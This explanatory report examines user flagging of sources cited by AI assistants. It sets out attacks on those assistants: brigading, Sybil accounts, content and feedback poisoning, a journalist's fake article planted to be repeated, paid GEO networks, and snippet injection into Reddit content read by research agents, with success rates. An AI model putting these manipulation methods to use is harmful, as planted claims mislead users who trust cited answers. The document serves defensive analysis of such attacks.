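# User flagging of the sources AI assistants cite, and how attackers could abuse it

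## What does flagging a source in an AI assistant involve?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews can search the web before they answer. The language model receives the fetched pages along with the question and writes an answer that cites some of them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets an assistant answer questions about news, prices and recent research that its training did not cover, but it also makes the answer depend on the quality of pages that almost anyone can publish.

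Some of those pages are wrong or out of date, and some exist only because somebody wants an assistant to repeat them. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) describes a study of websites published between 2022 and mid-2025. The researchers found that AI had written, or helped to write, roughly 35% of the newest sites, up from zero before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They were measuring how the text was produced, so the 35% doesn't show how much of it is true.

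One proposed remedy is to let users flag bad sources and to use those flags when choosing sources later. A flag is a user's report that a cited source is unreliable, manipulated or does not support the claim attached to it. How useful a flag is depends a good deal on the rest of the system, starting with how a page gets into an answer.

### From question to citations

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells. ChatGPT rewrites the question into something like "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and sends that to a search partner. After reading the first results, it may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The searches return candidates, which are pages the assistant may or may not cite. The assistant then selects some of them as references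 and writes an answer based on them, though it can alternate between searching and selecting several times.

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many pages ChatGPT retrieves and cites. They read the data that its servers send to the browser during an answer, which lists the rewritten queries, the retrieved pages and the chosen references. They asked ChatGPT 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, ChatGPT averaged about 1.5 queries, 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per answer. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on only 30 questions, it averaged nearly 12 queries and about 74 main candidates but still cited fewer than eight pages. Users may see fewer cited pages than these counts suggest, because the counts include supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but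 doesn't always show separately.

Users therefore never see most candidate sources, and they can flag only what the assistant shows them. They also do not see the search query that found a page. ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact question in the GPT-5.5 Instant runs, and for Chinese questions, about 70% of runs searched only in English. An operator who stores a flag with only the user's wording therefore loses part of the explanation for why the page came up.

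The same question also brings up different pages each time. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 distinct pages per question. About 45% of them appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Jiang and colleagues compared runs in pairs and found that, on average, 29% of the pages retrieved in either run appeared in both. The figure for hostnames, the part of a web address that names the site, was 40%. A flag on one exact page will therefore often have no effect the next time somebody asks the question, and a flag on the whole site will apply more often.

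The sources an AI assistant cites can change for reasons unrelated to the pages themselves. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that the analyst Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and found that ChatGPT's cited sources changed as its searches moved between retrieval systems with internal names such as Labrador and Bright. A user who flags a site and then stops seeing it therefore cannot tell whether the flag had any effect.

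### What the user is complaining about

Suppose the biotech researcher objects to one of the links. The page may be false, reporting a trial result that never happened. A drug company may have planted it on a site made to look like a medical news service. It may be machine-generated filler meant to attract search traffic, whether or not it is accurate. The assistant may have misread a good page, so that the page does not support the sentence citing it. Or the researcher may disagree with the page or work for a competitor.

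These complaints need different evidence. Showing that a trial report is false takes knowledge of the field. Showing that somebody planted a page takes information about who is behind it, which the page itself will rarely give, and every sentence on a planted page can be accurate. Filler is easiest to recognise from the rest of the site, such as when one blog covers tax law, extension cords and dog breeds in the same flat voice. A citation that does not support its claim is the easiest problem to check, because the reader needs only the answer and the page. But that error is the assistant's, so it should not lower the page's standing. Disagreement should not count against a page either, but users report it with the same button, and somebody who dislikes a page will usually call it false.

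A user could flag a passage, a page or a whole domain. A passage is the most precise target, but on a page that people keep editing, such as a Wikipedia article, it may be gone before anyone reviews the flag. Page-level flags are affected by the turnover that Jiang and colleagues measured. Domain-level flags cover more material and affect more innocent content, especially on sites built from user-generated content, such as Reddit, where one bad thread is little evidence about the others.

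### What the flag changes

An operator can put a flag to four uses, listed here in order of growing reach.

1. It can change that one user's own results. A blocked site disappears for the person who blocked it, and a mistaken flag harms nobody else.
2. It can open a review, in which a person or a program examines the source before anything else happens. False flags then cost the reviewers time, and the outcome is only as good as the review.
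3. It can move a trust score, a number attached to a page or domain that raises or lowers its chance of use in everyone's answers. If no review stands in between, the people who flag are in effect voting on what strangers will read.
4. It can enter training data, from which a model learns how to judge sources or write answers. The effect then spreads to pages that nobody flagged, and an operator cannot undo it by resetting a number.

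A simple formula shows what a trust score does. For a candidate page *p* and a question *q*:

score(*p*, *q*) = relevance(*p*, *q*) × trust(*p*)

The assistant ranks candidate pages by score, which is relevance times trust, and prefers those near the top. Suppose page A has a relevance of 0.9, page B has 0.8, and both start with a trust of 1, so A ranks first. If flags lower A's trust by a little more than a tenth, to below about 0.89, B overtakes it even though nothing about B has changed. If B's relevance were 0.3 instead, A would stay ahead until its trust fell to a third. Trust scores therefore affect rankings most when pages are similarly relevant, and much less when one page is far more relevant than the rest. Because trust does not depend on the question, a site that is careful about law but careless about medicine has the same trust score for both.

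OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks search results on "multiple factors". A lower rank makes a citation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant still cited 19% of the candidates beyond the fifteenth position.

### SlopStop, a working system

Kagi, a search engine funded by subscriptions instead of advertising, has published the rules of a flagging system in daily use. It launched the system, SlopStop, in November 2025 to deal with "AI slop", its name for low-value AI-generated content made to win rankings or attention. A user who suspects a search result is AI slop clicks the shield icon beside it and reports it. In *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), Kagi promises that a review team will then check the report against the company's own signals.

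According to Kagi's help page *SlopStop*, Kagi reviews each report individually, typically within a week, and doesn't change any rankings until the review is over. Several reports about the same domain speed up the review, but nothing on the page indicates that they affect its outcome.

If reviewers find that a page is AI-generated, Kagi labels it. Kagi downranks the domain only if it is mostly AI-generated, typically more than 80% of its pages, and judges subdomains separately. A site with 700 AI-generated pages out of 1,000 would normally keep its rank. This rule protects publishers who use AI for part of their work, but it also means the operator of a content farm can avoid downranking by having people write a quarter of the pages. Downranked pages stay in the index and can still appear in results, especially for specific queries, where they may have few rivals. Anyone can also report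 a page as "not AI slop", which triggers a re-review. If the objection succeeds, Kagi removes the label and adjusts the ranking.

A flag in SlopStop opens a review that can change results for everyone. Kagi also plans to build a large dataset of slop domains, partly from user reports, and use it to train its own detector for use across its products.

How often the reviewers are right is unknown. Kagi's *Changelog* (2026) shows that in January the company added a switch to turn SlopStop off, and in February it began publishing the results of reports. The August list of fixes includes a complaint that SlopStop had flagged Wikipedia's article on ChatGPT as slop. A forum post titled *SlopStop report feedback* may describe the opposite error. A user looking for an extension cord that could safely run a space heater reported an article that read as machine-written and got the verdict "Not Slop".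 The user pointed to the blog's huge number of posts on unrelated subjects and asked how Kagi had reached its decision. These two cases don't establish an error rate, but they do show that a reporter can see a verdict without the reasons for it, which makes the verdict hard to contest.

The extension cord example also shows the main limit of SlopStop as a model for assistants. The user needed to know whether the advice was safe, but Kagi's reviewers were deciding whether a machine had written it. Knowing who or what wrote the advice doesn't settle whether it is safe, because a person can write dangerous nonsense about wiring and a machine can copy out the correct table. SlopStop is good evidence that a company can run a review queue for flags, but weak evidence that such a queue could judge whether a site's claims are true, which is much harder to tell from the look of the site.

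### Feedback controls in the main assistants

Most assistants let users complain about an answer. Few let them complain about a source.

OpenAI has a web form for reporting content. According to its help page, the Model Quality team may review reported domains and may apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources in future. OpenAI gives no criteria or timetable on that page, and does not promise there to tell the reporter or the site what happened. The thumbs-down button inside ChatGPT is separate and attaches the complaint to the whole message. Meta has a form for reporting an individual source or link in a Meta AI response, but does not explain what it does with the reports.

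Google puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results. After choosing thumbs-down, a user can pick "Report a problem" and a category. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the submission includes the latest query and its search results, and the company uses feedback together with human review to evaluate and improve quality. Users can also favour individual sites, but only for themselves, and they can't mark a site down. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* extended Preferred Sources, a list of sites that a user has chosen, to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where links to those sites carry a label. Loew (2026), in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, reports that people had selected more than 600,000 different sources by August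 2026. You.com, another AI search service, goes further. Its *Trusted source management* describes a thumbs-up that makes its AI prioritise a source or domain.

Perplexity has a flag icon below the answer. Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?* lists misinformation and outdated information among the things to report there. A design review by AI Design Patterns shows that users can tick "Wrong sources" as a reason for a thumbs-down, alongside "Inaccurate" and "Out of date". This usefully separates bad sourcing from other errors, but the tick alone does not identify which source is wrong.

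In the Microsoft 365 apps, Microsoft also lets Copilot users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then asks what went wrong, unless a workplace administrator has turned feedback off. In Copilot Chat, users can inspect each citation and switch off whole types of data, such as messages from the company's internal network. Microsoft's *How can Copilot help you?* describes a flag icon below each response in the consumer version.

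Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users they can give a response a thumbs-down and advises them to check the cited sources themselves. To get a web address blocked, a person must prove that they own it, according to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. Members of the public can report content that they believe breaks the law or Anthropic's usage policies, but a page that is merely wrong usually does neither. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones.

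Even Kagi did not offer its source flag in its assistant. In the feature request *Make the shield menu ranking interface also available in the assistant*, Thibaultmol complained that anyone who spotted slop among the cited sources had to find the site again in ordinary web search to report it. The request predates Kagi's June 2026 rebuild of its Assistant. The thumbs-down that Kagi added to the Assistant in July applies to the response rather than to individual sources.

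When an answer draws on six or seven pages, a thumbs-down on the whole answer doesn't show which page was at fault, or whether any was. An operator with millions of votes could look for sites that are often cited in disliked answers. But even good sites would show this pattern if they cover bitterly disputed subjects.

### Terms for abuse

Operators of all these channels receive reports from people whose motives they cannot see. A contributor to the Kagi forum thread *SlopStop is doomed to fail* predicted that activists would report pages they disliked and marketers would push down competing results. The contributor had seen this happen on a local property site but cited no case on SlopStop. Four terms distinguish the possible attacks, and the examples that follow are invented.

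Brigading is coordinated flagging or voting by a group that wants a particular outcome. If 500 members of a campaign agree in a chat channel to report a newspaper's investigation of their leader, that is brigading, even though every account belongs to a real person.

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or group controls but presents as belonging to different people. A maker of cheap extension cords might open 200 such accounts under different names and run ordinary searches from each for a few weeks.

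Content poisoning means planting or editing web content so that an assistant retrieves it and repeats its message. The cord maker could publish a dozen seemingly independent buying guides that all list its thinnest cord as safe for heaters.

Feedback poisoning means submitting false flags, votes or ratings to make a system that learns from them behave as the attacker wants. Here the cord maker would use its 200 accounts to repeatedly report a safety agency's page as outdated until the page's trust score fell.

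In the formula, content poisoning adds candidates with high relevance, while feedback poisoning changes the trust values. Halving the trust of every competing page raises a page in the ranking exactly as much as doubling its own relevance would.

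## How do unreliable and planted pages get into AI answers?

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article about which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs. He made up the ranking and the championship behind it, put himself first and published the article on his personal website. According to Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Google's AI Overviews, Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT began repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not present it as true.

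Some answers included a note that the article might be a joke. After Germain edited the page to deny this, the assistants seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. A second invented ranking, of traffic police who hula-hoop, also worked. Gemini did not cite a source for the hot dog claim, so its users had no source to flag.

Germain's test shows that the trick can work but not how often, since he published no count of attempts and failures. He also chose one of the easiest possible subjects. Nobody else had ranked technology journalists by hot dogs eaten, so a search could find only his page. Researchers call a topic a data void when reliable sources have published little or nothing on it. A trust score helps little there, because a page with no competing pages ranks first however low its score falls. The assistant would also need a minimum score, and would tell the user that it found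 nothing reliable when no page reached it.

This void closed quickly. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the test on his blog on 25 February, in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), and a reader replied with an answer from Grok, xAI's assistant, that called Germain's article deliberately fake and mentioned the press coverage. The post's title is slightly misleading, because Germain was targeting assistants that search the web while answering, which is why he needed only a day. An operator can drop a page from its search results, but that does not remove a claim that a model has already learned in training.

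### Paying to appear in answers

Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation (SEO), which shapes web pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for AI assistants. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as stating facts clearly enough to quote, but it also includes content poisoning.

GEO vendors often promise visibility gains of "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, traces the figure to the paper that named the field. In that paper's experiment, GPT-3.5 answered each question from five Google results, one of which had been rewritten. The best rewrite raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier passages counting more, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. But the page was already among the five results given to the model. Martinez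 concludes that rewording can change how an assistant uses a page it has retrieved, but that no study in the survey shows a lasting, cross-platform effect on whether assistants find the page. The harder part for an attacker is therefore getting a page retrieved.

One way is to publish in bulk on sites that assistants already search. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a Chinese business that does this. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor, looked at which other clients the same accounts were promoting, and searched for those names to find more accounts. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these and collected 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. For all but the two articles they ordered, they inferred this from the titles and posting patterns.

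The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but on the video and article platform Bilibili the median account has nine followers. The articles therefore depend on search engines and assistants to find them. Nearly all the placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services, including skincare, liver tablets and exam courses. A growing share are rankings that put the client at the top.

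In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put ten buyer questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. For the nine questions about product categories, the assistants cited 1,580 distinct pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network's own accounts had written 4.5% of them. The share rises to 7.2% with apparent copies on other sites, and to 20% with every page that named the relevant client, which includes genuine coverage. Baidu's Wenxin took 18% of its cited pages directly from network accounts, many of them on a publishing platform that Baidu runs, while ChatGPT took none.

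It is less clear how much the articles changed the answers. In another 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. But clients that had published more articles were no more likely to appear, and some had independent coverage that could explain why they appeared. When a client had a bad public record, the planted praise did not hide it. Of 25 answers about a stock-advice company, 19 mentioned its regulatory penalty.

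The network's influence showed most clearly in answers about a bicycle brand, one of its clients. The network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, from 188 accounts, and many described a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Anyone who checked its citations would have found pages that supported the claim, because the network had planted it in several places. Google's AI Overviews handled the same question better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the brand's title to commercial promotion.

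### Adding text to pages that assistants already use

An attacker can also add text to an existing page instead of trying to get a new one found. Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread or edit most Wikipedia articles. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how well this works on deep-research agents, assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

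The Cornell Tech researchers first measured how much the agents rely on user-generated content (UGC). They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a broadband contract. Three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, drew between 17% and 23% of their retrieved pages from eight UGC sites, and more than half of those pages were from Reddit. The researchers could see only the citations in commercial products. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, which cited three such pages in 176 reports.

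An attacker also needs a page that the agent retrieves repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it. In each open system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a UGC page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. An attacker can find such pages with ordinary searches, without knowing what any particular user will ask.

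Zhang and colleagues did not alter any live page. They placed a program between each agent and its search results, and whenever the chosen page came up, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet. If the page did not come up, nothing changed. The chance of success is therefore the product of two numbers:

P(mention) = P(returned) × P(mention | returned)

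P(returned) is the chance that the search returns the altered text. P(mention | returned) is the chance that the report mentions the invented item if the search returns that text. The table gives the results for altering one page per topic.

| System | Altered text returned | Item named, if returned | Item named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
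| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the agents retrieved the altered text, they named the item in 38–51% of their reports. Altering the three pages that came up most often raised this to 42–62%. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer passage added at the end. The passage made up at most about 4% of the text they retrieved, but they still named the item in 30–53% of the reports for which the passage was retrieved.

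The attack's success varied widely by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports when its text was returned, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. The attack never began for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-generated page recurred.

After the researchers released an early draft, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit recognised that marketers were already doing something similar there and changed their moderation. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM. It retrieved the altered text for 99 of them, and 46 reports (10% of the total) recommended a compound that does not exist.

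These rates probably overstate the danger for an average question, because the team chose topics where people rely on forum advice. The open systems also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. Nobody has run the attack on the commercial products, and the researchers did not test how long the planted text would survive moderation. On the other hand, they put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to use it.

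The obvious remedy is to stop using UGC. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight sites in Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. This made the attack impossible on those sites. The average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system did not search for replacements. An automated grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers still say that blocking degrades quality, arguing that these measures barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a grader that rewards fluent writing will not mark a report down for lacking a customer's account of a cancellation call. But the loss of quality they measured was small. Blocking would also do nothing about a planted page on a site outside the list, such as Germain's.

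Automatic detection did worse. A common filter removes text that a language model rates as improbable, such as the garbled strings used in some attacks. Here the planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments, so the filter would have removed the genuine ones instead. Comparing the finished reports did not help either, because the poisoned and clean reports on the same question were nearly identical. The researchers calculated that having a language model screen every UGC snippet would require 7–11% more model calls, but they did not test how well the screening would work.

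### How much the assistants keep out

Assistants resist older kinds of spam. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real spam sites that had reached Google's top 50 results for some search term. The sites used five established tricks, such as stuffing a page with popular keywords or showing search engines different content from what visitors see. The team entered the same search terms into nine AI search tools, three times each.

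On average, the tools blocked 99.78% of the attacks. Of 1,000 attempts, about 157 failed because the tool did not search, and about 828 failed because the spam site was not in the search results. The tools left most of the remaining 15 out of their answers, so only about two reached the user. Much of the protection comes from rewriting the user's question. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries to Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam site.

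The 99.78% partly reflects how the researchers defined blocking. ChatGPT did not search for 76% of the terms, mostly because it treated them as statements instead of questions, which keeps spam out but is hardly a defence. The spammers had also designed these sites for Google. When Chen and colleagues built 450 test sites, pages tailored to the way AI tools search and quote did up to about twice as well as plain ones. But they had told the tools to search only the test sites, so the experiment compares planted pages with each other and gives little evidence of how they would fare against honest ones.

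*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measured the credibility of the sources assistants cite in normal use. The researchers asked four assistants about 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation, sometimes as a user checking the claim and sometimes as one who believed it. Based on published ratings of about 8,000 websites, the share of rated sources that were low-credibility sites ranged from 0.7% for Perplexity to 2.3% for GPT-4o.

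Those percentages look small because each answer cites many pages. GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations contained at least one disinformation source. Perplexity cited about six sources at a time, and 3.5% of its conversations contained one. When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, low-credibility sources fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. But the switch was automatic and happened in only about 10% of conversations, so the easier questions may account for some of the difference.

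The method can also miss planted pages, because Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of the calculation, and a personal blog or a newly created review site will usually have no rating. Germain's hot dog article, for example, would not have been counted. The figures are still good evidence that assistants seldom cite notorious sites.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for AI-generated pages instead. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a detection program, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Vykopal and colleagues found a much smaller share, but they were counting low-credibility sites rather than AI-generated pages.

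### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected political manipulation is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. One of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. Critics concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

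In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, later said that the chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their responses.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

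Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it. Five of their own prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked stories, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda articles. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to the narrow prompts. They argue that if the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have turned up for the well-known stories too. They attribute the errors instead to data voids, topics on which there is little reliable information to find.

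This is good evidence that the network had not broadly reshaped what chatbots say about the war. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because somebody can fill a data void on purpose, as Germain did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Lawfare describes both false stories that spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up and direct attempts to corrupt the assistants. In both cases, assistants are vulnerable on questions that few reliable sources have covered.

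Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see Kremlin propaganda, since both teams asked about claims they already knew to be false. The 5% also comes from only 13 prompts, so choosing a few different ones could have changed it considerably. The later audit by Vykopal and colleagues supports a middle position. They found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in the four assistants' answers about the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters led to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda. But even GPT-4o, which did worst on this subject, took only 4.6% of its rated sources from low-credibility sites.

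### What changed in 2026

On 15 May 2026, Google amended its spam policies to include attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in its definition of spam, so a site caught doing this can lose its place in search results. As PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out, the change applies existing rules to AI answers and adds no new ones.

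In Germain's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), a Google spokesperson also tells the BBC that the edit is a clarification. Germain replies that Google had described its anti-spam work on AI in 2025 and that his hot dog article had still succeeded. The week he was writing, an SEO specialist got Google to tell people about his own skill at building sandcastles. The article does report signs of progress. Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, thinks Google and ChatGPT may now be leaving companies out of an answer when the evidence for them is a list they published themselves. The article reports no confirmation from either company, and such a rule would not catch a company that pays someone else to publish the list.

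China acted more forcefully. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI and named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues found that rankings fell from 50% of the network's main Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles framed as buyers' questions became more common. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast. The researchers cannot prove that the publicity caused the change in format, but a filter trained on the old rankings would have missed much of the newer material.

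### What a reader could notice

A careful reader could have caught some of these pages. The hot dog ranking appeared on the winner's own website, and a quick search would have found no other trace of the championship. A reader who follows a link to a Pravda site may recognise the name, or at least see that every story takes the same side. But chatbots can make this harder by presenting the site as one voice among "conflicting reports", as they did in about a third of the responses that cited Pravda. In product rankings, a brand name repeated in the closing paragraph might make a reader suspicious, but it would not prove that anyone had paid. Among the rankings that assistants cited, 42% of those Tang and colleagues linked to the network had this repetition, compared with 16% of those with no link to it.

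Other manipulation isn't visible on the page. Each article about the bicycle brand looks ordinary on its own. The sign of manipulation is that 188 accounts were promoting the same client, often within days of one another. The platform that hosts the accounts can see this pattern, and an assistant's operator could look for it, but a person reading one cited article can't see it. Readers also can't spot a planted comment in a long Reddit thread, because it looks like any other customer's opinion.

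Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, tested an even less visible method. They changed one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention an invented brand, without recommending it or claiming it was better than its rivals. In the most favourable condition, 62.7% of the generated answers named the brand. The laboratory system searched only the researchers' own collection, with questions written to match the articles, so the rate on the open web would be lower. But a reader who opened the cited article would find an accurate, useful text with one company's name in it, and would have little reason to flag it.

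Readers can also misidentify the problem they report. Some spam sites show one text to search engines and another to visitors. Chen and colleagues found that such pages rarely got through, but when one does, a reader who clicks the citation finds nothing that supports the answer. The same thing happens if a moderator deletes a planted comment after the assistant has read it. The reader would reasonably report that the assistant had misquoted its source, and an operator who accepted that explanation would leave the planted page's trust score unchanged.

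## Can users recognise bad sources, and do they report them?

Flags can help an assistant only if users can tell good sources from bad ones and report the bad ones. Researchers have closely studied whether users can tell the difference, although mostly with news sites and mostly in the United States. They have much less evidence on how often people report the bad sources they notice.

### Judging whole news sites

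In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two groups of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted each one. The sites included mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites that cover real events misleadingly, and sites that publish invented stories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the fact-checkers', where 1 would be a perfect match.

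Much of this agreement came from the easy cases. According to Nieman Lab, both groups rated hyperpartisan and fake sites very low, but they disagreed much more about mainstream ones. Vykopal and colleagues found that assistants already cite few notorious sites, so an operator more often needs help choosing between two pages that both look respectable, where the public's ratings differed most from the experts'.

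People also did well partly because they distrusted sites they did not recognise. Columbia Journalism Review reports that only about 15% of respondents knew the hyperpartisan sites and about 9% knew the fake ones, and that those who knew them trusted them far more than other respondents did. Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites gave them a higher average score than mainstream outlets, 0.45 against 0.40. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who did not know a site, the crowd became much less accurate. Distrusting unfamiliar names works well on a list like this one, but it would count against careful specialist sites that few people know. It would also miss a comment planted on Reddit, because Reddit is well known.

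In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested whether people rate sites less honestly when they know the ratings have consequences. They asked 984 Americans to each rate 30 sites from a list of 89. The researchers told half of them at the start that the overall results would be shared with Facebook, so that highly trusted sites could reach more users. The correlation between participants' and fact-checkers' ratings was 0.877 in this group and 0.868 in the other, a difference well within chance.

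The informed group split slightly more along party lines, which is consistent with some people voting tactically. Democrats and Republicans did this about equally, so the effects cancelled out in the balanced average. That is reassuring about party politics, but the effects only cancel out when there are two opposing sides of similar strength. If a cord maker's employees mark down a safety agency, no opposing group has a reason to mark it up. The participants were also paid to take a ten-minute survey about sites the researchers had picked, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if the platform itself asked them.

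### Judging single articles

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked people to rate individual articles instead of whole sites. Facebook supplied 207 articles, chosen by software that favoured those that were widely shared, about politics or health, or predicted to be misleading. Each of 1,128 Americans rated 20 of them after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

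All three fact-checkers reached the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The ratings from a crowd of eight laypeople, balanced by party and told who had published the article, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the correlation among the fact-checkers. Crowds that weren't told the publisher's name needed 12 people to do about as well. When a crowd of 26 was told the publisher's name, there was an 86% chance that it rated a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen article that was not true.

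So a small crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because it was measured against the average of three fact-checkers, which varies less than any one fact-checker's rating. Even so, the result is impressive for people who had read two sentences.

William Godel and colleagues at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) got a less favourable result the same year. According to CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, they chose new articles from suspect sources each day and sent each one to about 90 Americans and six fact-checkers. The ordinary respondents gave 12,883 evaluations of 135 articles. The researchers treated the verdict chosen by most of the fact-checkers as the correct answer.

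*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that a crowd's most common answer was right less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker agreed with other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers reached 68% at best, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

The two teams gave people different tasks. Allen and colleagues included mainstream outlets, which laypeople find easier to judge, and many of their articles were months or years old. Godel's team used only low-quality sources and collected ratings within 72 hours of publication, often before anyone had debunked the story. It also gave participants the whole article rather than just the headline and first sentence. The researchers suggest all three differences as possible explanations but did not test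 which one mattered.

A user who comes across a planted page is closer to Godel's conditions, since the site is probably obscure and its claims may be unchecked. However, a later research review, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, found a strong correlation between the judgments of crowds and fact-checkers across many kinds of study. The experiments described here all used news, so they offer little guidance on whether people could spot a paid ranking of skincare products or one altered sentence in an otherwise accurate article.

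### Why a flag button is different from a panel

In these experiments, the researchers chose both the raters and what they rated, whereas users with a flag button decide for themselves whether to flag anything and which sources to flag.

An operator therefore learns less from user flags than from a panel of invited readers. If 12 invited people read a page and three call it unreliable, the operator knows that the other nine did not. If three users flag a page, the operator still needs to know how many others opened it and found nothing wrong. Three flags would be alarming if ten people had read the page, but might mean nothing if 10,000 had. Operators can record how many people open a page, but a reader who doesn't flag it may have approved of it, skimmed it or not known that the button existed.

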